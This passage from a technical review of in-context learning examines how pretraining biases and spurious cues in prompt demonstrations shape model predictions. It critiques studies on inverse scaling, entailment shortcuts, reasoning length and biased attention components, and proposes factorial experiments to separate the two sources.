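Training can also limit which labels a model produces at all. In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) asked two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to generate artificial credit card records. The prompt described the format and contained zero, one, five or ten real records. For each setting, they collected 10,000 valid records and measured their distance from the real data as half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and generated shares of each value. Fei and colleagues used the same kind of formula for domain-label bias. The distance is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the real and generated data have no values in common.

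| Feature | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, ten examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Type of purchase | 0.669 | 0.640 | 0.553 | 0.487 |
| US state | 0.727 | 0.379 | 0.735 | 0.302 |
| Gender | 0.125 | 0.441 | 0.002 | 0.305 |

Both models kept generating a small set of common occupations. Neither produced a fraudulent transaction in any of these settings, although 0.58% of the real transactions were fraudulent. Pelusi and colleagues call this categorical prior lock-in, meaning the model keeps using the label frequencies it learned in pretraining even when the prompt's examples come from a different distribution. They attribute it to in-context learning itself, which cannot adjust all the label probabilities at once without changing the weights.

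The occupation result is weaker evidence than it looks. The data contain 494 occupations, and even the most common accounts for only 0.75% of records. Ten examples can show at most ten occupations, which together cover at most 7.5% of the data. A model that copied only those ten, with no influence from its training, would therefore still have a distance of at least 0.925, not far below Mistral's 0.954.

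The model may also have generated no fraudulent transactions because the prompt contained no examples of them. The paper doesn't report whether any of the ten examples was fraudulent, but if they were a random sample, there was about a 94% chance that none was. A model that sees ten legitimate transactions and generates more of them is following the prompt.

The results for the other features suggest that the lock-in isn't general. Examples roughly halved the distance for US states but made the gender shares much less accurate, particularly for Mistral, whose shares had been almost perfect with no examples. The small sample seems to have pulled the model away from a good prior.

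Tuning Qwen with LoRA on a tenth of the real data reduced its distance for occupations to 0.155. The tuned model generated 12 fraudulent records, compared with the 58 implied by the real rate, so it can generate the missing labels. But tuning also gave it far more than ten records, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of seeing more examples.

### Larger models and familiar text

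Larger models may follow flipped labels more readily, but they follow some other unusual prompts less readily than smaller models do. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse, found cases of this. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 submissions.

In a winning task called Memo Trap, the model is given a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and told to end it with "heavy", although the familiar ending is "fonder". Most model families became steadily worse at this task as model size increased. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

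Another task, Redefine, sets π equal to 462 and asks for its first digit. In every model family tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

These results are easier to reconcile with those of Wei and colleagues if size has two effects. A larger model remembers familiar text better, and it may also learn more from each demonstration. Memo Trap in its basic form has no demonstrations, so only the stronger memory matters. A flipped-label prompt repeats the unusual mapping in every example, which gives the larger model more chance to learn from the demonstrations.

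McKenzie and colleagues also tried up to 72 demonstrations, or as many as fitted in the prompt. These improved the trend with size for most tasks, as this explanation predicts. But Anthropic's early models still became worse at Memo Trap as they grew, and DeepMind's Gopher models became worse at Redefine, although the demonstrations raised accuracy at each size.

Adding demonstrations sometimes lowered accuracy. In the Resisting Correction task, a model has to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. In all three model families tested with different numbers of demonstrations, accuracy first rose as demonstrations were added, then fell at the two largest numbers.

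### Hindsight neglect

One contest task, hindsight neglect, tests a shortcut that the demonstrations contain. The model has to judge whether a person was right to accept a bet. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is its average result over many repetitions. The prompt has ten correctly labelled demonstrations. In all of them, people win money on good bets and lose it on bad ones, so the outcome is a spurious cue that predicts every label in the demonstrations.

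The first two rows below come from the demonstrations, and the third is a test question.

| Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% of earning $5 | −$818.55 | loses $900 | no |
| 30% chance of losing $5, 70% of earning $250 | +$173.50 | earns $250 | yes |
| 94% chance of losing $50, 6% of earning $5 | −$46.70 | earns $5 | no |

In the test questions, the outcome and the expected value always point to opposite answers. A model that guesses scores about 50%, and one that answers based on the outcome scores close to 0%. The smallest models scored near chance, but accuracy fell below chance in models trained with roughly 10²² arithmetic operations or more. The drop was large in the DeepMind and Anthropic families.

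McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to the difference in difficulty between calculating expected values and picking up a simpler pattern in the examples. Small models can do neither. Medium-sized models pick up the pattern and become consistently wrong. A still larger model may be able to infer the real task from the question and stop depending on the examples, which would raise accuracy again.

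Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% in GPT-4, according to OpenAI figures that McKenzie and colleagues cite. Google's PaLM models showed a similar recovery. So Tang and colleagues' claim that larger models use shortcuts more may hold for only part of the range of model sizes.

The preference for outcomes may not come only from the demonstrations. People often judge decisions by their results, and the training text reflects this. The demonstrations may have strengthened an existing preference, taught a new rule, or done both.

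In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) repeated nine of the contest's tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows how results on four of the tasks changed over time.

| Task | Temptation | Older models, with increasing size | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini |
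|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | Judge by the outcome | Fell below chance, then recovered in PaLM | 100% | Mostly near-perfect |
| Repetitive algebra | Copy the latest answer | Mixed | Nearly perfect | Mostly near-perfect |
| Memo Trap | Complete the familiar quotation | Mostly worse | Below chance | Longer reasoning helped o3 and o4-mini; Sonnet 4 did better without reasoning |
| Redefine | Use the usual meaning | Worse, with some noise | Not reported | Stable for o3 and o4-mini; Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning |

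In the repetitive algebra task, the first nine of ten demonstrations have the answer 39, the last has 35, and the correct answer to the test question is 39. In several older model families, larger models copied the last answer more often than smaller ones.

GPT-4 resisted the misleading examples in hindsight neglect but not the familiar quotations in Memo Trap, so a model can overcome one kind of shortcut and still fail on the other. The near-perfect scores of the 2025 models also call for some caution, because the contest's data were already public and the models could have trained on them.

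### Size and surface cues in sentence pairs

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines how model size affects reliance on cues that models mostly learn in training. Its Shortcut Suite tests whether models can tell if one sentence entails another. For example, "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" does not entail "The professor recommended the bankers", even though it contains that sentence word for word. A model that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer that it does.

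Three parts of the suite have only two possible answers, "entailment" and "non-entailment". In these parts, the second sentence reuses words from the first, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. The table gives the accuracy of the LLaMA2-Chat models, in per cent, on pairs where this overlap is misleading. The three demonstrations were chosen at random from MultiNLI, an ordinary entailment dataset, and contained no planted cue.

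| Prompt | Model size | Shared words | Continuous part | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 7B | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 |
| No demonstrations | 13B | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| No demonstrations | 70B | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Three demonstrations | 7B | 75.3 | 59.5 | 33.1 |
| Three demonstrations | 13B | 48.5 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Three demonstrations | 70B | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| No demonstrations, step-by-step reasoning | 7B | 46.0 | 42.1 | 34.1 |
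| No demonstrations, step-by-step reasoning | 13B | 74.6 | 56.8 | 41.7 |
| No demonstrations, step-by-step reasoning | 70B | 69.7 | 44.7 | 25.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more, both with and without demonstrations. For LLaMA2-Chat, the results with three demonstrations clearly support this, but the results without demonstrations don't. Without demonstrations, on two of the three cues, the 13-billion-parameter model did worst and the 70-billion-parameter model did best.

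A model could also get low scores like these by favoring the word "entailment", regardless of overlap. This probably explains the results for ChatGLM3-6B, which, with demonstrations, scored 100% on the pairs with real entailment and 0% on the others. On the balanced standard test, which has three labels, it scored 35.6%, close to the 33.3% it would get by always giving the same answer. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 57.8% on that test, so it didn't always answer "entailment"; its failures depend on the kind of sentence pair.

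Some larger models do not follow the trend. With three demonstrations, GPT-4 scored 99.3%, 71.3% and 92.0% on the same three kinds of misleading pairs. Without demonstrations, the 70-billion-parameter model in the newer LLaMA3 family did better than the 8-billion-parameter one on shared words but worse on the other two cues. It scored 11.1% on grammatical units, compared with 40.1% for the smaller model.

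Ordinary demonstrations made some of these biases worse. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the researchers compared examples from MultiNLI with examples from the same dataset as each test. The "yes" columns contain pairs with real entailment, and the "no" columns contain misleading pairs.

| Examples in the prompt | Shared words, yes | Shared words, no | Continuous part, yes | Continuous part, no | Grammatical unit, yes | Grammatical unit, no |
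|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 83.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 40.2 |
| MultiNLI | 93.3 | 38.7 | 91.3 | 23.3 | 96.7 | 9.3 |
| Same dataset as the test | 86.3 | 90.3 | 81.7 | 56.3 | 82.3 | 35.0 |

The MultiNLI examples moved the model towards "entailment" on every kind of pair. The examples contained no planted cue, so they seem to have brought out a tendency the model already had. An accidental pattern in three examples could also have contributed.

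Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with examples than with none, even when the examples came from the test's own dataset. Their figures show this for only two of the three groups of misleading pairs, where accuracy fell by 2 and 5 points. Averaged over "yes" and "no" pairs, these examples improved accuracy for all three cues, including a rise from about 77% to 88% for shared words. Examples that resemble the difficult cases can therefore help, at least when they include both answers.

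Step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) helped LLaMA2-Chat-13B most, raising its accuracy on pairs with misleading grammatical units from 0.8% to 41.7%. GPT-4 improved from 80.0% to 94.0% on the same pairs but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% when the overlap was a continuous part of the sentence. Writing out the steps doesn't help if one of them contains the shortcut. In the example about the bankers, Gemini-Pro wrote that the two sentences had identical structure and concluded that one entailed the other.

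### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of steps, so a small error has more room to grow. Gema and colleagues varied how much nine such models reasoned, requesting budgets of up to about 16,000 tokens for some. The nine included Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since replaced.

In one task, the models predicted students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt listed each student's hours of study, sleep, exercise and social life, along with a stress level. In the real data, study time is by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. The researchers tested 500 students with 0, 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades. They measured the typical size of the errors as

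RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (predicted grade − real grade)² ]

Without examples, longer reasoning increased the errors of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini. Other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. For one student with a grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning. After a short chain of reasoning that treated nine hours of daily exercise and too little sleep as problems, it predicted 6.7.

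Both the good first guess and the bad revision come from the model's training, because this prompt contains no grades to learn from. With 8 or 16 examples, all nine models made smaller errors, and only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. The reasoning text showed that the examples helped because the models looked for students with similar habits and based their predictions on those students' grades.

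Examples from the wrong group had the opposite effect. In one constructed version of the data, more study went with higher grades overall (a correlation of 0.63) but with lower grades within each group of students (about −0.96). When the examples and the test students came from the same group, the error was only 0.2 to 0.25, so the models adopted a pattern that contradicts the common belief that study raises grades.

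When the examples came from a different group, the error rose to between 1.2 and 1.5 and stayed there whether the models wrote 100 tokens of reasoning or 20,000. The relation between study and grades had the same direction in every group, so the models could have learned it and still got the level of the grades wrong. More reasoning cannot supply that level if the prompt doesn't contain it.

Familiar wording can also trigger the wrong method. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles, such as one that mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant puzzle sentences tended to improve accuracy when the researchers controlled the reasoning budget, most of all for o3. They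 attribute this to the extra text making the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

### When the prompt outweighs training

The additive formula from Bigelow and colleagues offers a way to compare these results. Without steering, the log-odds of following the demonstrations are b + γN^(1−α), where b is the starting preference and N the number of demonstrations. If training opposes the prompt, b is negative, and the prompt begins to win when

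N = (|b| / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, a preference twice as strong takes four times as many demonstrations to overcome. If eight flipped demonstrations bring a model to log-odds of 0, then 32 would make it prefer the flipped label as strongly as it originally preferred the ordinary one. This is only an illustration, since nobody fitted the formula to these flipped-label experiments, but it shows why a near-even result at eight demonstrations is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

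The formula also allows the size effect to go in either direction. Suppose a larger model has twice the starting preference (b) but learns three times as much from each example (γ). With no examples, it will resist the prompt more strongly than the smaller model, but with α = 0.5 it needs fewer than half as many examples to change its answer. This would fit both Memo Trap and the flipped-label results of Wei and colleagues. If b grew faster than γ within a model family, the larger models would instead need more examples.

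As in the Bayesian account, more examples help only if they distinguish the task from the cue, and the ten example bets in the hindsight neglect task don't. A model can reach the right answer there only by using what it learned in training about good decisions, so the user needs that knowledge to outweigh the cue.

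## Why the two sources are hard to separate

A model that approves a bad bet because the person happened to win may have taken this habit from its training text, from the ten bets in its prompt, or from both. The answer looks the same in each case. The flower example shows the problem in numbers. Suppose the log-odds of "positive" come to 0.4 for a negative review that mentions flowers, and that the review's content alone contributes −1.0. Many combinations could account for the remaining 1.4:

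| Explanation | Content | Label prior | Cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instinctive bias only | −1.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Acquired shortcut only | −1.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

An experimenter doesn't know the contribution of the content either, so there are three unknowns and one observation.

A second measurement helps. Deleting the flowers from the test review, with the same prompt, would lower the total by 0, 1.4 or 0.7. But this includes any link between flowers and "positive" that the model already had, so the experimenter has to repeat both measurements with a balanced prompt and subtract the result:

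acquired effect = [L(paired, cue) − L(paired, no cue)] − [L(balanced, cue) − L(balanced, no cue)]

L is the log-odds of the label paired with the cue. The first term in each bracket describes the demonstrations and the second describes the test review.

These four measurements can show that the model learned a shortcut from a prompt. The conjecture of Song and colleagues implies that this acquired effect would be smaller if the model had less instinctive bias. That is much harder to test, because it requires changing the bias without changing anything else that affects learning.

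### Recognising a task and learning one

A change to the demonstrations usually affects both task recognition and task learning. Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two with three kinds of prompt:

| Setting | Labels in the demonstrations | Template | Intended to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Describes the task | Both abilities |
| Random | Drawn at random from the task's labels | Describes the task | Task recognition |
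| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, matched consistently to the true classes | Gives no description | Task learning |

The experiments used GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, OPT models with 350 million to 66 billion, and LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion. Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. The 16 datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and relations between sentences.

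Accuracy with random labels improved little with larger models or more demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model already scored about 10 points above chance in this setting, and the smallest OPT model about 5 points. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. In small models it was mostly lower than with random labels, but with 32 demonstrations the largest models did much better with abstract labels than with random ones. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct, ordinary ones. LLaMA-65B also improved but remained less accurate with abstract labels than with ordinary ones. The rise was steeper for sentiment than for entailment, which is a harder task.

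Pan and colleagues conclude that even small models recognise tasks, while only large ones learn new mappings well. The evidence for the second claim is stronger, because a flat curve in the random setting could result from two opposite trends. A larger model might recognise the task better but also lose more accuracy from the wrong labels. Random labels also carry some information in any single prompt. With two labels and eight demonstrations, about 14% of prompts have at least six correct labels, and another 14% have at least six wrong ones. The effects of these prompts cancel out in the average only if correct labels help the model as much as wrong ones hurt it.

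The abstract setting has a different problem. It changes the label words and removes the task description at the same time, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. The model may also recognise the task from the inputs alone, since a list of film reviews suggests sentiment whatever the labels are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that apparent learning of a new mapping could be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model connects the pattern in the prompt with a concept it already knows. Feature bias also persists when the labels are abstract. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models the labels "1" and "0", and the models' predictions still followed sentiment over punctuation.

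### What the conjecture can take from this study

Song and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their conjecture, although the experiments did not test it. The results do suggest that a large model might pick up more shortcuts because it is better at learning mappings from demonstrations, including bad ones, a point also made elsewhere in the survey.

In these results, the ability to learn mappings grew with model size, while performance that relied on existing knowledge stayed flat. If shortcuts grow with size for this reason, stronger task learning is enough to explain the growth without instinctive bias.

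Pan and colleagues matched symbols to classes at random for every prompt, which also averaged out the variable that the conjecture is about. Their data could still have supported a partial test. The prompts in which "0" stood for the negative class agree with the model's bias and the others oppose it, so comparing the two groups would show whether agreement helps a model learn a mapping. This would not test spurious cues, because the mapping in these prompts was the real task.

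### Competition during pretraining

Another way to vary the bias is to compare different models, or checkpoints of one model saved during training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found a complication when they applied the random and abstract settings to checkpoints of open models. These included six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and several models with 2 or 7 billion. For most models, they used 16 checkpoints spaced evenly over training, plus the final one.

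They counted an interval between two checkpoints as competitive if accuracy rose in one setting and fell in the other, with both changes larger than one percentage point. The strength of the competition was the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain:

strength = |change in the ability that fell| / |change in the ability that rose|

If accuracy with random labels fell by 2 points while accuracy with abstract labels rose by 4, the strength would be 0.5. Every model showed some competition, and a few showed it in more than half of the intervals. The two abilities usually peaked at different checkpoints.

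Opposite movements by themselves are weak evidence of a trade-off. If the two accuracies changed independently, with increases and decreases equally likely, they would move in opposite directions half the time. So even the models with the most competition were not necessarily far above chance, although general improvement during training should make the two accuracies move together more than half the time.

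Models with stronger average competition tended to do worse at in-context learning at the end of training, with a correlation of −0.591. Even if all eleven listed models entered the calculation, this correlation would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Model size could also explain part of it, because larger Pythia models generally showed less competition, and larger models usually do better at in-context learning. Within a training run, the relation was even reversed, with in-context learning improving in 78% of the competitive intervals for MiniCPM-2B and 57% for Amber-7B.

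This makes comparing checkpoints a poor way to test the conjecture that a strong preference blocks learning inside a single prompt, and it doesn't show that the conjecture is true. If a later checkpoint relies more on its existing knowledge and also picks up fewer shortcuts, the preference may have blocked the shortcuts, or the model may have become worse at learning from demonstrations.

Closed training data make comparisons between models harder still. For most commercial models, outside researchers can't check how often a cue accompanied a label in training, so an association that seems to come from the prompt may have been learned in pretraining. The test set may also have been in the training data. Song and colleagues warn that models tend to do well on benchmarks they have already seen. A model that has memorized the correct answer to a test review will resist a planted cue, and its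 apparent robustness will reflect memory rather than how it uses demonstrations.

### What a content-free input measures

When a calibration method estimates the label prior by giving the model "N/A" as an input after the demonstrations, the estimate combines the model's existing preference for a label with any skew in the demonstrations. Song and colleagues attribute the whole estimate to the context.

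The invented readings below show what happens when an experimenter tries to take the combined figure apart.

| Before the "N/A" input | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.2 |
| Four positive and four negative, averaged over many orders | 0.5 |
| Six positive and two negative, averaged over many orders | 1.1 |

The difference of 0.6 between the last two rows comes from the label counts, apart from any influence of the particular reviews. The difference of 0.3 between the first two is harder to interpret. The balanced demonstrations favour neither label by number or order, but they indicate that the task is sentiment analysis and that the next word should be a label. With no demonstrations, the probability of "positive" may reflect how likely the word is in any kind of text. The model's preference between the two words can change once the prompt indicates the task.

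So neither measurement isolates the instinctive bias. The first leaves out the demonstrations, so it measures the model in a different situation from in-context learning. The second measures the model during in-context learning, but the result depends on which demonstrations the experimenter chose.

The obvious control for a shortcut, deleting the demonstrations to see whether the error disappears, has the same problem. If the error disappears, the cue may have caused it, or the model may have answered differently because it could no longer infer the task from the prompt. A better control keeps the number of demonstrations, the format and the labels the same, and changes only how often the cue appears with each label.

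### The conditions in the trigger experiment

Tang and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing the trigger in the demonstrations alone, in the test inputs alone, and in both. Their results are good evidence that the models learned something from the prompt.

The control prompt contained no trigger, so the trigger first appeared in the test input. A stricter control would put the trigger on demonstrations of both labels, making it just as familiar to the model but useless for predicting the label.

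None of the conditions varied the strength of the model's bias toward the target label before it learned the cue. The results give one average drop for each model, dataset and trigger, with no separate figures for target labels the model was already biased toward and those it wasn't.

Two other choices probably narrowed the range of biases in the experiment. Selecting prompts by validation accuracy tends to discard those that push a model strongly towards one label, because they do badly on balanced data. The researchers also left out tasks on which a model gave nearly every input the same label. For example, both GPT-2 models labelled every post in the OLID dataset offensive, so the paper reports no drops for these models on that dataset.

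These choices made sense for an experiment about triggers, since the output of a model that always gives the same answer can't show whether it detected one. But the choices also removed many of the cases in which an instinctive bias would be strong enough to affect the cue. The experiment shows that models can acquire shortcuts when their label bias is moderate, but not whether a stronger bias would make this easier.

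### A factorial test

A factorial experiment varies two factors and measures every combination of them. Here the factors would be the cue and the prior. The demonstrations either pair the cue with a target label or show it equally often with each label, and the prior either favours or opposes the target label. Every test input contains the cue, and the target label is always incorrect. The log-odds in this table are invented.

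| Prior | Cue balanced | Cue paired with the target label | Effect of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the target label | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Opposes the target label | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = [1.9 − 0.6] − [0.2 − (−0.6)] = 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5

If the prior and the cue only added together, pairing would have the same effect in both rows, so the first row would end at 1.4 instead of 1.9 and the interaction would be 0. The conjecture predicts a positive interaction. A negative one would mean that the model learns less from the pairing when it already favours the label.

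The marked demonstrations might shift every answer towards the target label, including answers to reviews without the cue. The experimenter can measure this general shift by repeating all four cells with the cue deleted from the test inputs, and then subtract it before calculating the interaction.

The test also needs many prompts, because the interaction combines four uncertain measurements. Suppose the log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.0 and each cell uses a separate set of prompts. With ten prompts per cell, the number Tang and colleagues averaged over, the standard error of the interaction would be 2/√10, or about 0.63, which is larger than the effect. Detecting an interaction of 0.5 with 80% probability would require about 125 prompts per cell. Using the same reviews in all four cells would reduce that number.

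### When accuracy gives the opposite answer

Measuring accuracy instead of log-odds could reverse the conclusion of this test. In the top row of the table, where the prior favours the target label, the model gives that label with or without the pairing, because both 0.6 and 1.9 are above zero. In the bottom row, where the prior opposes the target label, the pairing changes the answer. For a test set of reviews like this one, accuracy would stay the same in the first case but fall from 100% to 0% in the second. The cue would seem to work only against the model's bias, even though it has a larger effect on the log-odds when it agrees with that bias. With other starting values, a purely additive cue can look amplified, as in the earlier example of a prior and a cue that together cross the threshold.

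In real models, too, a change to the prompt can move the log-odds towards the correct answer, but not far enough to make it the more probable one. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of open models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same words with "not". The models gave the correct answer to the negated prompts the higher probability in only 45% to 58% of cases, yet adding the negation moved the log-odds towards that answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs.

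Log-odds can also hide part of the amplification when a model's probabilities have a ceiling. For example, if it never gives any label a probability above 0.9, its log-odds can't exceed about 2.2. A cue that would otherwise raise them from 0.6 to 2.6 would seem to add only 1.6 instead of 2. An experimenter can reduce this risk by choosing test reviews whose log-odds stay well away from the extremes and by checking whether the interaction grows steadily across several strengths of prior.

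### Changing the prior without changing the task

To fill the two rows of the table, the experimenter has to make the prior favour the target label in one and oppose it in the other. The bias has to be present while the model processes the prompt, because a constant added to the output can't affect how the model processes the demonstrations and would always produce an interaction of zero.

One way to separate the two sources is to change the label words. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2 7B, given film reviews with no demonstrations, predicted "positive" more often than "negative". The imbalance was larger with "good" and "bad", while with "satisfied" and "disappointed" the model favoured the negative word. An experimenter could therefore keep a cue paired with favourable reviews and change only the label words. However, "satisfied" may suggest a different task,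 such as sorting customer feedback, and a model may connect some label words with a review more easily than others.

Neutral label words, such as "foo" and "bar", remove most of the meaning that connects a label with a review or a cue. They would make a useful third row, but they can't replace the other two because they bring the prior close to zero instead of setting it for or against the target. An interaction of 0.5 could mean that a favourable prior helps the model learn the cue or that an unfavourable prior hinders it. If pairing the cue has an effect of 0.8 with neutral labels, as in the opposed row, the favourable prior helps. If the effect is 1.3, the unfavourable prior hinders learning.

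Neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar" also disturb the experiment by removing a hint about the task. Pan and colleagues found that small models in particular did badly with abstract labels, so a smaller cue effect might come from poorer learning in general. The experimenter would still have to swap the two words between the classes, and any feature bias would remain.

Swapping the target label keeps the label words the same, which controls for how familiar they are and how clearly they identify the task. Half of the prompts pair the cue with "positive" and the other half with "negative", so a model's bias towards "positive" favours the target in the first half and opposes it in the second.

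But the swap changes the test inputs, which have to be negative reviews when the target label is "positive" and positive reviews when it is "negative". If the model finds negative reviews easier to classify, the two halves differ in difficulty as well as in the prior. Comparing paired and balanced prompts on the same reviews removes any constant difference in difficulty, but not a difference in how easily a cue can sway the model on each kind of review.

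The swap also reverses any affinity between the cue and the label. Using a cue with no obvious connection to either class, such as a random string of letters, reduces this problem. Combining both methods, using several pairs of label words and making each class the target in turn, would show whether the interaction depends on the prior or on one particular choice of words.

### Removing biased components

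Researchers might avoid some of these complications by examining the model's internals. If the label prior and the cue relied on different components, researchers could switch off one set and measure the effect on the other.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues looked for components that push a model towards one label whatever the input. They examined attention heads and feedforward vectors. A feedforward network transforms the information at one position in the text without looking at other positions, and its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The researchers converted each component's output into scores for the label words and marked the component as biased if it met three conditions:

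- its output gave high scores to the label words;
- it favoured some labels over others;
- its contribution hardly changed from one input to another.

They then set the contribution of the marked components to zero. They chose the thresholds by searching for the combination that gave the most even average label scores on 20 examples per class. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-2 7B with one demonstration per class. SST-5 has five grades of sentiment, TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, and COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect.

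| Dataset | Unchanged model | Without marked feedforward vectors | Without marked attention heads | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 94.17 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| SST-5 | 46.97 | 47.09 | 52.68 | 53.79 |
| TREC | 72.92 | 73.04 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 69.20 | 68.50 | 69.00 |

On SST-2, removing the feedforward vectors raised accuracy by 6.95 points and removing the attention heads raised it by 7.00, but removing both raised it by only 7.32. Either change apparently corrected most of the same wrong answers, so accuracy can't show how much each kind of component contributed. The SST-2 results therefore can't be divided into instinctive bias from the vectors and prompt influence from the heads. On TREC, the same division would attribute almost all of the harm to the heads.

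The criteria don't identify the source of a bias either. One marked head, in layer 16, attended more to the last demonstration regardless of the correct answer, and still did when the researchers reversed the order. This tendency comes from training, but the label it favours depends on which demonstration is last. That demonstration is the same for every test input, so the resulting bias is constant and meets the third condition as easily as a preference for the word "positive" would.

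Different tasks also shared some biased heads. Removing eight common ones raised average accuracy on six datasets from 70.84% to 73.98%, while removing components selected separately for each task raised it to 74.84%. This suggests that training produced a general tendency in the shared heads. It still doesn't separate the two sources, because removing a head that always favours the last label would help on every task, whichever label came last.

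Zhou, Feng and colleagues measured instinctive bias more cleanly by adding up the label scores of the relevant feedforward vectors. They did this without running a prompt, so no demonstration could influence the totals. The totals favoured "positive" over "negative" and "good" over "bad", but "disappointed" over "satisfied", in line with the model's predictions. However, the calculation weights all the selected vectors equally, whereas when the model processes a prompt, the input determines how active each vector is.

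The examples used to find the biased components affect whether a head that responds to a spurious cue is removed with them. If only some examples contain the cue, the head will vary between inputs and be kept, but if all of them contain it, the head will look constant and may be removed. Researchers could use this in a factorial test by selecting components on inputs without the cue, removing them, and measuring whether the cue's effect in log-odds shrinks. A smaller effect would fit the conjecture, but the removed heads might also have helped to carry the cue. Song and colleagues raise a related concern about removing neurons. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated terms, so removing it may also remove useful knowledge.

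### Late-layer shortcuts in negation

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention differently in their study of negation. From a chosen layer onwards, they let each token attend only to itself and the first token, so the later layers could not bring in information from the rest of the prompt. They tried every starting layer and recorded the best result. The dataset had 162 questions in four wordings, and the figures are percentages.

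| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts, late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. The researchers conclude that late attention heads promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian", and override earlier processing that handles the negation correctly. The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same questions they used to measure accuracy. About a third of the answers remained wrong, so these heads can't explain every failure.

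They then tested checkpoints of OLMo-2. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining, then rose again and levelled off, while the log-odds responded to negation from an early stage. This is fairly direct evidence that the shortcut formed during pretraining, because the prompts contained no worked examples that could have caused it.

In experiments by Halawi and colleagues, late attention heads in GPT-J copied wrong labels from the demonstrations in few-shot prompts. Restricting late attention could therefore suppress both a preference from training and a rule from the prompt, and finding a shortcut in the late layers doesn't reveal which of the two it came from. To find out, researchers would need to record the same heads with no demonstrations, with a cue that appears equally often with every label, and with a cue paired with one label. If the heads push harder towards that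 label with the paired cue than in the other two conditions, the extra push must depend on the prompt. The conjecture predicts that this extra push will be larger when the model already favours the label.

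## Changing the prompt to weaken shortcuts

It takes careful experiments to tell whether an error comes from training or from the prompt, but the answer determines which remedy can work, so it matters even to someone who only wants correct answers. An acquired shortcut comes from the prompt, and editing the demonstrations can remove its cause. An instinctive bias comes from training, so a prompt can only outweigh it while that prompt is in use.

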